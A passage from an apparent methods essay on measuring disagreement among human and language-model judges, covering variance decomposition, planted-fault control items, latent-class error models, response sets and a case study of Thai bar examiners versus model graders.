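This residual is larger than the pattern and occasion noise that Borgohain and Mariathas take it to be, because their model has no term for the case itself. The residual therefore also includes ordinary differences between responses that met a criterion and responses that did not. Their figures allow a rough estimate of the noise. Two physicians gave opposite verdicts on a case about 22% of the time. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18, so about 61% of the variance lies within cases. Subtracting the physicians' 2.4% leaves about 59% for pattern and occasion noise. The remaining 23 percentage points of the residual are differences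 between cases.

Even the corrected figure doesn't show why physicians disagreed. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict the disagreements from the medical specialty, the wording of the criteria and the length of the responses, with little success. A model that used a numerical representation of the full text did no better than chance.

HealthBench's own labels were more useful. In a separate exercise, physicians had agreed on whether each conversation involved uncertainty and whether more information could reduce it. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across these groups:

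| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Share with disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |

Genuine medical uncertainty made almost no difference, possibly because physicians who know the evidence is unsettled can still agree that a response should say so.

These labels could show something the variance components could not, because they contain information about the conversations that the verdicts lack. Similarly, someone who knew that the instructions for the policy reports did not specify an audience would have a reason to suspect that judges read report 2 differently, which they would not have from the scores alone.

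The labels still don't show which disagreements come from different readings and which come from errors. They combine unclear wording with missing information, which *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) treats as separate problems. They also describe the patient's conversation rather than the grading criterion. An incomplete conversation may be harder to assess, so some of the additional disagreement could come from mistakes.

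Borgohain and Mariathas stress that the labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Measures of this type are often low for yes-or-no outcomes, so a low value does not show that the effect is negligible. If the cases with missing context or ambiguous phrasing had produced disagreement at the 13.2% rate, there would have been about 31% fewer disagreements across the three groups. This estimate assumes that the missing or unclear information caused the difference, which the study cannot establish.

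Most cases (94.1%) had only two physician graders, so most disagreements had no majority. No physician graded the same case twice, so pattern noise cannot be separated from occasion noise. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise might make up 20% to 40% of the residual, but they base this on a study of pathologists.

### Judges who rate the same item twice

That study found that even experts can be inconsistent with their own earlier judgments. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* recounts that pathologists looked again at breast biopsies they had diagnosed six months earlier. They repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of ductal carcinomas in situ, an early form of cancer that has not spread, but for only 53% of benign samples with atypia, meaning abnormal-looking cells.

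Comparing judges' repeat ratings with the ratings of other judges helps to interpret disagreement between them. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), people gave numerical ratings to ambiguous pictures of events, and some repeated the task five months later. Their two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.788, while the correlation between different people was 0.673. If we treat these as ordinary correlations and ignore differences in general leniency, about 67% of the variance came from the images, 12% from stable differences in how people saw particular images, and 21% from people's inconsistency. On this rough estimate, most of the disagreement between two people came from inconsistency in each person's own ratings.

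Judges can be inconsistent about matters that seem factual. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), experts twice marked the errors in 90 AI-written descriptions of video clips. In Italian, their agreement with themselves had a kappa of 0.66 on whether the wording sounded too English, but only 0.19 on whether a name was missing. The second figure is less reliable because experts used that label only 26 times. They also had 24 labels to choose from, including "wrong character" and "bad character description", so an expert may have noticed the same flaw both times but labeled it differently.

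A judge may also change a verdict because their interpretation has changed. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compares one expert's analyses of the same three Sumerian myths, made months apart. The expert divided the texts into segments and labelled each segment's role in the chain of cause and effect. The segments stayed much the same, but the labels changed in every myth, with similar sequences of labels starting one step earlier or later. Random lapses would be unlikely to produce such an orderly pattern, though the evidence comes from a single reader.

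For a 2009 evaluation, Grossman ruled on whether documents concerned the destruction or retention of evidence. She later judged ten of them again without seeing her earlier decisions. She repeated five decisions, reversed three and called the other two documents arguable, an option the original form had not offered. The ten were difficult cases, because Cormack had either considered them arguable or disagreed with her. He had classed all three documents on which she reversed herself as arguable. If that was right, neither of her decisions on those three was an error.

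### Components for model judges

Repeat ratings are cheap to collect from language models, so researchers can estimate every component. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each. The variance divided as follows:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Essay | 56.7% |
| Essay topic | 3.5% |
| Judge | 16.7% |
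| Judge-by-essay interaction | 14.3% |
| Judge-by-topic interaction | 1.0% |
| Differences between repeat scores | 7.8% |

Unlike the HealthBench physicians, these 12 judges differed greatly in overall strictness. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the strictest model's average score was 219 points below the most lenient model's. Their correlations with human scores were still similar, between 0.47 and 0.56, because adding a constant to a judge's scores does not change their correlation with human scores.

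General strictness is fairly easy to correct. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to estimate each model's average deviation from the human scores, then subtracted it. This only reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. A strict model is also not necessarily mistaken if the rubric is vague about the cut-off between two grades.

The variation between repeat scores depends heavily on the model and its settings. Sunkavalli ran the judges with a setting that makes their output partly random, and this randomness accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation, depending on the model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), where each judge scored the same responses 50 times, measurement error made up about 42% of the variance for GPT-4o-mini and 23% for GPT-4.1-mini. Repeat scores can also appear more consistent than they are. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) initially found almost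 perfect consistency because the software had stored the models' first answers and returned exact copies for 99.8% of the repeats.

Averaging over repeated ratings removes inconsistency but keeps any consistent error. A second part of Sunkavalli's study used four sets of English essays in which two trained human raters had scored every essay. On three of the four sets, even the best model's averaged scores were further from the human scores than the two raters' scores were from each other.

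Variance components remain useful for deciding where to look. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) analysed a safety benchmark on which differences between model judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the item-by-judge interaction for 16.7%. It recommends recalibrating or removing a judge whose average is far from the others', and reviewing individual cases when the interaction is large. But that judge may be the only one applying the rubric correctly, so someone should check a sample of verdicts before removing it.

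Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, uses a task with known answers to show how little a reliability figure can reveal about errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against lists of ten claims and was wrong in 4.72% of its verdicts. KR-20, a standard measure of how consistently the claims on a checklist rank the answers, was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones.

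The match was partly a coincidence, because the model's errors clustered in a way that raised the coefficient. But simulations confirmed the general problem when KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 at a fixed error rate of 4.72%, depending on how much the answers varied in quality. A judge with a 10% error rate could also produce nearly the same value as one with a 20% error rate. Comparing the model's verdicts with the correct ones was far more informative. The model had accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present.

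## Estimating how often judges err, using items with one defensible answer

Zhu could count Claude Haiku's mistakes because each claim was either in the answer or missing from it. Evaluators can do something similar for open-ended work by adding *control items*, which they build or choose so that only one verdict is defensible. Disagreement on these items can come only from errors, so its rate shows how often errors alone make judges disagree. If the judges disagree more often on the real items, differences in interpretation may explain the excess.

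### Making control items

The most flexible method is to plant a fault, for example by changing one figure in a sound policy report so that it contradicts the report's own source table. The evaluator then knows what is wrong and can choose how obvious to make it. The evaluator can also give judges the untouched copy and count any failing verdict as a false alarm. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering reasoning, counts a fault as caught only if the judge flags the faulty step and passes the same step without the fault.

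The fault has to violate a requirement in the specification. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted single errors, such as a wrong dose, into AI answers to medical questions. The rubric score usually stayed the same, largely because the rubrics did not cover the altered fact. A judge who applies such a rubric faithfully has not made a judging error, even if the answer is dangerous.

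Specialists should also check the faults. When pairs of clinicians reviewed 117 of Farrow and colleagues' altered answers, they agreed in only 69% of cases on whether the error could change the patient's diagnosis or care. For *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, a trainee inserted errors into 100 reports, and senior radiologists decided together which errors to keep, settling on 397.

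Reading the judge's reasons also helps. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), one model accepted 28 faulty code changes but named the defect in 16 of its reviews. It may have decided that the task did not require the behaviour in question, which would be a matter of interpretation.

If a program can check the output, as with a word limit or a sum, the correct verdict does not depend on opinion. But such checks cover only a small part of what makes a report good. Pairs in which one output is better on every criterion are closer to ordinary judging, and no weighting of the criteria can reverse the result. These pairs still require criterion scores that nobody could reasonably dispute.

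Evaluators can also use real outputs on which experts agree after discussion. These outputs contain natural faults rather than invented ones, but choosing them by agreement introduces its own bias.

### Estimating the share of conflicting readings

Suppose two judges give pass-or-fail verdicts, and each errs with probability $e$, independently of the other. On a control item, they disagree when exactly one of them errs, which has probability

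$$d = 2e(1-e)$$

Let $a$ be the share of real items on which the two judges' readings dictate opposite verdicts. On the other items they disagree with probability $d$, just as on the controls. Where their readings conflict, they disagree unless exactly one of them errs, since a single error makes the verdicts match. Total disagreement is therefore

$$D = (1-a)d + a(1-d) = d + a(1-2d)$$

and solving for $a$ gives

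$$a = \frac{D-d}{1-2d}$$

The judges of the 100 policy reports disagreed on 30, so $D$ is 0.30. The estimate of $a$ then depends heavily on the error rate:

| Error rate $e$ | Disagreement from errors alone $d$ | Share with conflicting readings $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| 0.18 | 0.30 | 0 |

A small set of controls cannot distinguish between these rows. If judges err on 12 of 100 controls, the 95% confidence interval for $e$ runs from about 7% to 20%, and $a$ could be anywhere from 0 to 23%. With 48 errors on 400 controls, $a$ could still be anywhere from about 8% to 20%.

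The estimate covers only conflicts between these two judges. If both happen to assume the reports are for legislators, the vague phrase "policy audience" adds nothing to $a$.

The formula also assumes that judges are as likely to pass a faulty item as to fail a sound one, which is often untrue. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) replaced some of an AI judge's scores for teaching videos with wrong ones, then asked 12 people with teaching experience to check the scores. These experts caught 44% of the wrong scores and objected to 10% of the correct ones.

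Two judges with a miss rate $m$ of 0.56 and a false-alarm rate $p$ of 0.10 would disagree on 21% of controls if one control in ten were faulty. When the judges read an instruction differently, so that one should pass the item and the other should fail it, they disagree with probability $(1-m)(1-p) + mp$, which is 0.45 here, but the simple formula gives 0.79. With $D$ at 0.30, the correct value of $a$ is 37%, but the simple formula gives 15%. Evaluators therefore need both sound and faulty controls, and should report the two error rates separately.

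### How many planted faults judges catch

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that the supplied tests missed. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, 2026) planted errors in 30 recent papers and ran AI reviewers on them. Litvak (*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, 2026) did the same with ten psychology papers. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a similar test of the checks on AI-written scientific code.

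| Study | Judges | Planted faults | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 12 people with teaching experience | 26 wrong scores | 44% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | One hidden defect in each of 71 tasks | 39% found and fixed |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | AI reviewers | 177 errors in astrophysics papers | 1% to 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | AI reviewers | 180 errors in machine-learning papers | 2% to 81% |
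| Litvak | AI reviewers | 100 errors in psychology papers | 30% to 71% |
| *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* | A series of checks | 65 code defects | 98% |

Physicians did no better than the programmers. The summary *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians did not adequately address the errors.

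Among the models tested for one role in the code pipeline, those that caught more defects also tended to reject more of the defect-free controls. But in one group of 113 false rejections, most of the objections were about real weaknesses in the tests or code, so the controls were less sound than their label implied.

Detection rates also vary widely within a study. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed the defect in 8% of attempts at one programming task and 75% at another. In Dong and colleagues' study, the experts caught 29% of scores that were wrong by two points, 41% of those wrong by three and 55% of those wrong by four. The error rate on a set of controls is therefore a poor guide to the error rate on real items unless the controls are about as difficult as the real items.

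### Controls that are easier than the real items

Easy controls make the estimate of $e$ too low and the estimate of $a$ too high. Litvak's first set of planted errors was so basic that the models caught nearly all of them. The best system's score fell to 71% after Litvak made the errors subtler, partly by deleting important information instead of inserting mistakes.

*Agreement Without Alignment* required each of its five model judges to tell clearly good items from clearly bad ones before the main experiment. All five passed, yet their Krippendorff's alpha on real HealthBench items was only 0.375. The test was meant to catch malfunctioning judges, and anyone who used it to estimate the judges' error rate would have blamed almost all the later disagreement on the rubric. Similarly, the TradeoffBench models got every control right but still broke an explicit rule when the criteria conflicted.

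The remedy is to match the control items to the real ones in length, subject, time allowed and kind of fault. Grading the faults by difficulty also helps. Zubeldia and colleagues planted subtle, clear and blatant errors, and their three strongest systems caught between 57% and 73% of the subtle ones. An evaluator could measure the judges' error rate at each level of difficulty and weight each rate by how common faults of that level are in real outputs.

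Their frequency may be unknown, though. Litvak points out that the distribution of errors in real papers is unknown, and that estimates based on what AI reviewers find miss the errors those reviewers never catch. Evaluators can report a range for $e$, based on easier and harder controls, instead of a single value. If $e$ is between 8% and 15% for the policy reports, the judges' readings conflict on 9% to 22% of items.

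### Judges who recognise the controls

Judges who suspect a test may work harder than usual. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first-round solutions had done. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but an obvious failure also seemed to make people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

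Confidence ratings did not reveal the lapses. In 79% of the tasks where participants left a hidden defect in place, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Evaluators can reduce this problem by hiding the controls among real items. Dong and colleagues warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but did not tell them about the planted scores, which looked like all the others. Zubeldia and colleagues spread each paper's errors over three copies, with no more than four in any copy. The controls should also not have a higher share of faulty items than the real outputs, or judges may learn to expect faults.

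### Errors that judges share

If both judges make the same error, they agree, so the error does not show up in $D$. In one of Dong and colleagues' teaching videos, the narrator placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct.

A misleading cue can cause many judges to make the same mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?*, by Dratsch and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones.

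Models share errors too. On Litvak's leaderboard, seven of the 100 planted errors escaped all 11 systems, and all seven were omissions. If the systems had missed errors independently, fewer than one planted error in 5,000 would have escaped them all.

The formula for $d$ assumes that judges err independently, so it gives too high a figure when they tend to err on the same items. Suppose each judge errs on 12% of items, and on half of those the other judge errs too. Then exactly one judge errs on 12% of items, not the 21% the formula gives, and $a$ is 24% instead of 15%. Evaluators can avoid this by setting $d$ to the judges' rate of disagreement on the controls instead of calculating it from $e$. This works only if judges share errors as often on the controls as on the real items.

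### Why expert agreement makes controls too easy

Experts may disagree about an item because the instructions are unclear or because a fault is hard to see. Keeping only the items they agree on removes both kinds of item.

Suppose judges err on 4% of easy items and 20% of hard ones, and the real items are half easy and half hard. Errors alone would make the judges disagree on about 20% of items. If $D$ is 0.30, $a$ is then 17%. But if requiring the experts to agree leaves only easy items as controls, the estimate of $a$ rises to 26%.

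Screening planted faults can have the same effect. Dong and colleagues discarded 8 of their 34 altered scores because the experts' consensus was unclear or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. This made the remaining items fairer controls, but it would also have excluded a fault like the DNA replication mistake, which all the experts missed.

Evaluators can recover some hard items by having experts discuss them. If experts first disagree about a report and then agree because one of them points out a contradictory figure, the evaluator should keep the report. Their initial disagreement is evidence that the fault is hard to spot, and the contradiction leaves only one defensible verdict.

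### Estimating error rates without controls

Latent-class models estimate error rates from the verdicts alone. In the best-known one, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, each item has a true answer $Y$ that nobody observes. Each judge has a table of probabilities, called a confusion matrix, in which $C_{k,\ell}$ is the chance that the judge answers $\ell$ when the truth is $k$. Given the true answer, the judges err independently, so for judges A and B

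$$P(\ell^{A}, \ell^{B} \mid Y=k) = C^{A}_{k,\ell^{A}}\, C^{B}_{k,\ell^{B}}$$

An algorithm starts with rough values for the matrices and uses them to estimate how likely each answer is to be true for each item. It then uses those estimates to update the matrices and repeats both steps until the values settle. In effect, it gives more weight to judges who tend to agree with the others.

Pass-or-fail verdicts from two judges are not enough on their own to estimate the judges' error rates. The verdicts yield three independent proportions, but the model has five unknowns: the share of items that deserve a pass and two error rates for each judge. Adding a third judge or some items with known answers would supply enough proportions. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to two language models and used 400 human-labelled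 examples to set the starting values.

The more serious limitation is the assumption that every item has one true answer, which amounts to setting $a$ to zero. For the policy reports, if error rates are equal and symmetric, this assumption would put each judge's error rate at about 18%, even if every disagreement came from the phrase "policy audience". If two judges assumed the reports were for legislators and a third assumed they were for ministry specialists, the model would tend to treat the third judge as unreliable.

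A related model called GLAD estimates how difficult each item is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that GLAD gives each judge a single ability score and assumes that errors are symmetric. GLAD also assumes that each item has one true answer, so an ambiguous item looks difficult. Chew and colleagues allow each labeller to have a separate true answer for an item, and propose a way to check whether separate answers suit a task better than a shared one.

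Other statistical models do not assume that errors are independent. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) presents one for repeated verdicts from a language model, which tends to repeat its mistakes. This method can sometimes estimate error rates without any known answers, but it is more vulnerable to wrong assumptions about how the language model errs than methods that rely on a random sample of human-labelled items.

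## Recording each judge's reading and measuring agreement among those who share it

Control items show how often judges err, but not how each judge interpreted the instructions. Asking the judges is the most direct way to find out. An evaluator who knows each judge's reading can then check whether judges with the same reading disagree less often than judges with different readings.

### How to record a reading

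The quickest method for judges is to tick their interpretation on a list before they see any output. For the policy reports, they could tick "legislators", "ministry specialists", "both", "someone else" or "I had nobody particular in mind" as the audience. This takes seconds, and nobody has to work out what the answers mean. Most of the work falls to whoever writes the list, who has to find the likely readings in advance, perhaps through a pilot.

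A list can also change the verdicts by alerting some judges to an ambiguity they would not have noticed. A judge who would otherwise have given little weight to the audience may tick "legislators" and then hold every report strictly to that choice. To measure this effect, an evaluator can leave the question out for a random half of the judges and compare pass rates and disagreement rates between the two halves.

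Each judge can write a sentence or two about what the instructions require, again before seeing the output. Free text avoids suggesting answers, but it takes longer, and two people then have to sort the statements into categories without seeing the verdicts. Some statements, such as "people who work in policy", will be too vague to sort. Writing a statement may also make judges more careful, so they may err less often than judges who just start grading. The effect on a language model is more direct, because the model generates its verdict from text that includes any reading it has already written down.

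Some differences in interpretation appear only when a judge sees a particular case. A judge who has never considered whether a four-page report is "concise" can't state a reading on that in advance. Asking about a sample case, such as whether four pages would be too long, works better here.

The third method is to collect a response set by asking judges to mark every verdict they consider reasonable for each report. It needs no list and no sorting, but judges have to spend longer thinking about each report. It also doesn't reveal why a judge marked more than one verdict. A judge may mark both "pass" and "fail" because the audience is unclear, the report is borderline or a figure is impossible to check. Some judges will mark both to avoid a hard decision. If the evaluator also needs a single verdict, asking for it first keeps the question about reasonable verdicts from influencing it, although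 some judges will then mark only the verdict they have already given.

### Comparing judges who share a reading with those who do not

Suppose pairs of judges grade the policy reports after ticking an audience, which produces 200 pairs of verdicts:

| | Pairs | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reading | 150 | 21 | 14% |
| Different readings | 50 | 29 | 58% |
| All | 200 | 50 | 25% |

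If the 50 pairs with different readings had disagreed at the 14% rate, they would have produced 7 disagreements instead of 29. The other 22, or 44% of all 50 disagreements, are attributable to the difference in readings. Roughly that many would disappear if everyone adopted the same reading.

The samples are small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 to 29 disagreements. The interval is too narrow if the same judges or reports appear in many pairs, because those pairs are not independent.

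The readings call for opposite verdicts in more than 22 pairs, because an error by one judge can make the two verdicts match when they should differ. If the 14% comes entirely from independent errors that are equally likely in either direction, the formula for control items gives (0.58 − 0.14) / (1 − 2 × 0.14) = 0.61, or about 31 of the 50 pairs. In the other 19 or so, the judges had different audiences in mind, but the report deserved the same verdict from both.

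### What can distort the estimate

Judges may invent a reading to fit a verdict. A judge who overlooked a wrong figure and passed the report might later explain that legislators only care about the recommendation. This moves the pair and its disagreement from the first row of the table to the second. If this happened in 10 of the 29 disagreements in the second row, the correct table would have 31 disagreements among 160 pairs with the same reading and 19 among 40 pairs with different readings. The number of disagreements attributable to readings would fall from 22 to 11. The main advantage of recording readings before judges see the output, rather than asking for reasons after the verdict, is that it largely prevents this error.

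Difficult reports can also inflate the estimate, because they may give rise to both more readings and more errors. The same 200 pairs might break down like this:

| Reports | Same reading: disagreements / pairs | Different readings: disagreements / pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 / 120 (7.5%) | 4 / 10 (40%) |
| Hard | 12 / 30 (40%) | 25 / 40 (62.5%) |
| All | 21 / 150 (14%) | 29 / 50 (58%) |

Most of the pairs with different readings now involve hard reports, on which judges disagree 40% of the time even when they share a reading. If the judges in all 50 pairs shared a reading, we would expect about 17 disagreements (40 × 0.40 + 10 × 0.075) rather than 7. That leaves only 12 attributable to different readings.

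With three or more judges per report, an evaluator can avoid this problem by comparing pairs of judges within each report. But the judges may still differ in other ways. Someone who skims the instructions may pick an unusual reading and also miss errors in the reports. Assigning readings at random would address both problems, but it requires a new round of judging.

Categories that are too coarse have the opposite effect. Two judges who both tick "legislators" may still differ over whether a legislator needs cost estimates. Their disagreement would be counted as one between judges who share a reading, so the 14% is not purely an error rate. Control items can be used to check this. If the judges disagreed on only 8% of controls that were as difficult as the real reports, errors alone would explain about 16 of the 50 disagreements, leaving 34 attributable to different readings instead of 22.

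Categories can also be too fine. If the people sorting free-text answers treat "legislators" and "members of parliament" as different readings, pairs who agree about the audience end up in the second row. This usually lowers the 58% and makes readings seem less important than they are.

### Why forced choices conceal response sets

Most existing datasets contain only one verdict per judge, which usually isn't enough to work out the judges' response sets. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) explains why with the model $O = F(E\,\theta^*)$. The options judges tick ($O$) depend on their considered response sets ($\theta^*$), but also on their errors ($E$) and on how they choose a single option ($F$).

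Suppose judges make no errors, so $E$ changes nothing. With the options "pass" and "fail", there are three possible response sets: only pass, only fail, or both. If judges who find both reasonable tick "fail" with probability $f$, the model becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} O_{\text{pass}} \\ O_{\text{fail}} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1-f \\ 0 & 1 & f \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \theta^*_{\text{pass}} \\ \theta^*_{\text{fail}} \\ \theta^*_{\text{both}} \end{pmatrix}$$

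These are two equations with three unknowns, even if the evaluator somehow knows $f$. Suppose 40% of judges tick "fail" and $f$ is two thirds. All of these populations fit:

| Only "pass" reasonable | Only "fail" reasonable | Both reasonable | Ticks for "fail" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| 50% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 40% | 0% | 60% | 40% |

In the first population, 40% of judges think a pass would be wrong, and in the last, none do. Recruiting more judges makes the 40% estimate more precise but doesn't help to choose between the rows. In practice $f$ is also unknown, which allows even more possibilities.

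Guerdan and colleagues prove that, when judges make no errors, forced choices reveal their response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning that every response set corresponds to a single option on the form. Adding a clearly defined option for "either verdict is reasonable" meets this condition. Telling undecided judges to always tick "fail" does not, because their ticks would look the same as those of judges who consider only a fail reasonable.

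Response sets make $F$ unnecessary but do not remove $E$. A judge who misses a false figure may mark only "pass", but would mark only "fail" after a careful check. Collecting response sets on control items helps because the evaluator knows which set a careful judge should give. The model also assumes that everyone judging an item has the same chance of making each error and picks from a set in the same way. A panel that mixes careful and careless judges would violate that assumption.

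Response sets also show which disagreements are firm. If one judge marks only "pass" and the other only "fail", each rejects the other's verdict. If one of them marks both, a disagreement between their single answers may exist only because the form made that judge choose one.

### How much difference response sets make

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as factual consistency, relevance and toxicity. They selected a judge model by its agreement with human ratings, then measured how well it did a job such as deciding which outputs to filter out. Models selected using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than models selected using response sets.

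This happens because judges differ in how they choose when several verdicts seem reasonable. A draft of the paper that covered eight models estimated how often a model that had rejected a summary as not fluent would also have accepted "fluent" as a reasonable answer. The estimates ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across the models. A judge model can therefore find the same verdicts reasonable as a human but choose a different one, and standard validation penalizes it for the difference.

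The existing datasets contained only forced choices from people, so the researchers partly simulated the human response sets by assuming a value for the same probability and varying it. They used one value for all items in a task, although some items are surely more open than others. The 31% is also the worst case. In the eight-model draft, the best forced-choice measures did almost as well as response sets until the assumed probability reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Those measures compared the judge model with the full split of human votes instead of the majority verdict.

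Evaluators who already have a large set of forced choices may not need to start again. Guerdan and colleagues suggest collecting both forced choices and response sets for a small sample, then using it to estimate how people choose from their response sets. In the draft, 100 items were enough to select judges almost as well as with complete information, though the human response sets for those items were simulated too.

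### Bar examiners and a rule that left a gap

A study of law examiners shows how much a single agreement figure can hide. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three qualified examiners independently graded the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. Five participants wrote the answers, three each. For each answer, the examiners all had the same question, official answer and grading regulation.

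Under the regulation, an answer's score depends on both its conclusion and its reasoning. An answer with the correct conclusion gets 0 to 1 points out of 10 if its reasoning is unusable, 2 to 5 if some of it is acceptable, 5 to 6 if the reasoning is acceptable, 7 to 8 if good and 9 to 10 if very good. The regulation does not specify how to score an answer that reaches the correct conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law.

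Three answers to the second question did exactly that. They left out Section 1023/1, an exception that protects people who deal with a company in good faith. Three model judges graded the answers from the same documents:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Examiner B | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Examiner C | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
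| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |

All three models named the missing section in their explanations for all three answers, so they had not simply overlooked it. In their comments on the first answer, Examiner A considered the omission decisive, while Examiner B thought the answer covered the exception implicitly.

Krippendorff's alpha for the three examiners was 0.36 on all 15 answers, which might suggest that they were poor graders or that legal essays are a matter of taste. Dividing the answers by question gives a different picture:

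| Answers | Examiners' alpha | Models' alpha |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| The 5 answers to the second question | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| The 10 answers to the other two questions | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The negative alpha means the examiners' scores for the same answer differed more than scores drawn at random from all their scores on that question. On the other two questions, they agreed as closely as the models did.

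Dividing the examiners by how they treated the omission shows the same thing. B and C had an alpha of 0.76 on all 15 answers. Akarajaradwong and colleagues also calculated alpha for every panel of three from the six graders. It was at most 0.49 for the ten panels that included A and at least 0.63 for the ten that did not.

Removing any outlier tends to raise agreement, so these figures alone don't show that A had a different reading. A's scores on the rest of the answers are better evidence. On the three disputed answers, A averaged 1.33, B 6.67 and C 7.17. On the other 12, A averaged 5.50, B 6.25 and C 6.08, so A was not much stricter in general. The judges still disagreed on some of those 12, including one answer that received 0 from A, 4 from B and 3 from C.

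It is less certain that the regulation allows both treatments of the omission. Akarajaradwong and colleagues consider both legitimate, but they report that examiners generally give low grades to answers that omit a decisive section. That supports A, and a stricter interpreter might say B and C were wrong. The evidence also comes from only three disputed answers and one dissenting examiner. With just 15 answers in total, the 95% confidence interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71.

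The researchers inferred the examiners' readings from their scores and comments rather than recording them in advance, so the grouping partly depends on the disagreement it is meant to explain. A better test would have been to ask each examiner beforehand how to grade a correct conclusion that omits the decisive section, then check whether the answers predicted the scores.

### Sorting 26 model judges by their scores

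The study then extended the panel to 26 model judges and sorted them by their average score on the three disputed answers. An average of 5 or more counted as agreeing with B and C, and 3 or less as agreeing with A. Twenty-two models agreed with B and C, three fell in between and only one, GPT-5.4 Nano, agreed with A. Nano was inconsistent, giving two of the answers 0.5 and 1 but the third 5.5.

The models' high agreement therefore doesn't show that the regulation was clear. They mostly avoided the interpretation that one of the three examiners adopted. An evaluator who chose a model judge because it agreed with the examiners' average would probably also be choosing the majority's reading.

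The two groups are also too coarse. Only 16 of the 22 models had averages within the 6 to 8 range that B and C gave, while four were below it and two above. On the first answer, the three main models called the reasoning "acceptable", a third position between A's "unusable" and B and C's "good".

Grouping judges by average score can suggest a reading of the instructions that no judge holds. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, but its average of 4.83 on the disputed answers put it in the middle group.

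Similar scores can also hide an error. GPT-5.4 Mini gave the disputed answers 7.5 to 8, so the rule grouped it with B and C, which gave high scores because they judged the reasoning adequate. Mini's explanations consistently described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete, but it put the answers in the category for good reasoning because their conclusions were correct. Its scores are judging errors because they contradict its own assessment of the reasoning.

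## Asking judges for their reasons and classifying the disagreements

GPT-5.4 Mini's explanations revealed an error that could not be seen in its scores. An evaluator can look for such cases systematically by asking every judge for reasons, showing the judges one another's reasons, and classifying each dispute by its cause. Researchers who have tried this disagree sharply about how often judges are simply wrong, largely because they defined errors differently and chose different people to identify them.

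### Collecting and coding the reasons

The evaluator first draws a random sample of disputed items and a smaller one of undisputed items. The undisputed items show how often judges agree while making the same mistake, and they keep judges from assuming that every item they see again has a problem. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviews 46 cases in which language models disagreed with human labels, and blames many of the disagreements on the human labellers. The paper acknowledges that its review left out cases where models and labellers agreed, so it cannot show how often both were wrong.

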